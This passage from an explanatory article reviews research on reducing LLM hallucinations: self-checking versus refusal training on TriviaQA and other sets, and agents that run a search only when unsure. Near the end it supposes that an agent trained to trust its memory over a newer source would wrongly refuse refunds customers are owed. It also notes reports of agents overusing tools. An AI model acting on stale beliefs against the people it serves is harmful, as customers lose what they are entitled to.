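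Training on such examples could also teach the model the false first answer. To avoid this, Altinisik and colleagues tested versions with masking, which leaves false answers in the text but doesn't train the model to produce them.

Besides coverage, they report precision, which is another name for attempted accuracy, and recall, the share of questions the model could answer that it still answers. To estimate recall, they count a refusal as a loss if the original model had answered the question correctly. The table pairs each refusal-trained model with the self-checking version that had the closest share of wrong answers. All the questions are trivia questions from TriviaQA.

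| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal | 70.2% | 9.5% | 79.7% | 88.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-checking | 75.8% | 9.7% | 85.5% | 88.7% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, refusal | 64.3% | 6.9% | 71.2% | 90.3% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, self-checking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 77.1% | 91.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, refusal | 46.6% | 13.2% | 59.8% | 78.0% | 78.9% |
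| Gemma-2-2B, self-checking | 49.3% | 13.2% | 62.5% | 78.9% | 82.9% |

At nearly the same error rate, self-checking kept 2.7 to 6.2 percentage points more right answers. The original Gemma-2-9B got 77.0% right and 22.0% wrong. Self-checking removed 70% of its errors and about 8% of its right answers. The simulated confidence signal described earlier would lose about 40% of the right answers to remove as many errors. However, errors may simply be easier to spot on TriviaQA.

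Self-checking also compared well with sampling, where the model abstains unless at least half of several new answers agree with its first. On Gemma-3-12B, both methods got about 72% to 73% right, but sampling got 13.7% wrong while one self-checking version got 8.8% wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, sampling got only 2.1% wrong, less than any self-checking version, but it got 58.4% right. A mix of sampling and the original model would get about 71% right at the error rate where self-checking got 75.8% right.

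Results were less consistent on three other sets of questions. Altinisik and colleagues write that self-checking reduces hallucinations there compared with refusal training, but in their figures the two Gemma-2 models gave more wrong answers with self-checking on all three sets. In most cases they also gave more right answers, so the comparison depends on how many right answers were gained for each additional wrong one. On HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts, Gemma-2-9B got 26.1% right and 16.1% wrong with one version of self-checking. A mixture of the original and refusal-trained models would get about 20% right at that error rate, so the trade-off still improved. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, Gemma-2-2B got 23.6% right with either refusal training or self-checking without masking, but it got 27.6% wrong with self-checking and 20.0% wrong with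 refusal training. The masked versions of self-checking did somewhat better.

The damage to general knowledge was small. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by at most 1.6 percentage points and sometimes rose slightly. But MMLU doesn't test coding or creative work. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters, so the effect on leading models is unknown. Developers also can't freely reuse one model's training examples for another. Gemma-2-9B hardly abstained after learning from examples that a Qwen model had written.

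The method keeps more correct answers, but it delays the visible reply because the trained model has to write a question, two further answers and a comparison first. Altinisik and colleagues contrast the method with others that need extra model calls, but they publish no timings.

### Searching only when unsure

An agent with a search tool can look up a doubtful fact instead of withholding its answer. According to Yona and colleagues, such tools remove the need for a model to remember everything but create a control problem, since the agent has to decide when to search and whether to believe the results. They argue that an agent can make both decisions well only if it knows when it is uncertain.

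In a hypothetical example, an agent answers 100 questions. Without search, it would correctly answer 65 of the 70 questions it is more confident about and 15 of the 30 it is doubtful about. Whenever it searches, it uses the result as its answer. The table shows how many of the 100 answers would be right, depending on how often a search gives the right answer.

| When the agent searches | Searches | Right if search is right 90% of the time | Right if search is right 98% of the time |
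|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Only when unsure | 30 | 92 | 94 |
| Always | 100 | 90 | 98 |

Searching only when unsure beats abstention in both columns, because the agent answers all 30 doubtful cases and gets most of them right. If each search takes three seconds and they run one after another, the 30 searches add 90 seconds. Searching every time would add five minutes.

With a 90% reliable search, selective searching also produces more right answers than searching every time, because the agent is right on 93% of its surer answers without searching. With a 98% reliable search, selective searching saves time but leaves more errors than searching every time. A better search tool can't fix the five wrong answers among the surer 70, because the agent never looks those up. Search is almost perfect on simple factual questions like those of Haas and colleagues, so an operator might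 reasonably let the agent search every time for such questions.

The case for selective searching is stronger when search results are unreliable. In tests by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, misleading results lowered GPT-4o's score far more than correct ones raised it. Judging by its scores, searching would lower its average if more than about 21% of results were misleading and the rest were correct. An agent that can recognise what it already knows can avoid some of this risk by searching less.

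The argument is better developed than the evidence on how agents actually search. Yona and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026, including work by Qian and colleagues, for the claim that agents systematically overuse tools. They also warn that agents may search too little, but they don't measure either problem themselves. Benchmarks that score only the final answer can hide unnecessary searches, because an agent that looks up everything may still get full marks.

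They suggest penalising agents for looking up facts they already know and for trusting sources that contradict their knowledge. The first penalty makes sense if it reflects how long a search actually takes, since a quick lookup before an irreversible payment may be worth the delay even when the agent is fairly sure. The second could do harm. If a shop changed its refund policy after the model's training, the page that contradicts the model is right, and an agent trained to rely on its memory would refuse refunds that customers are owed.
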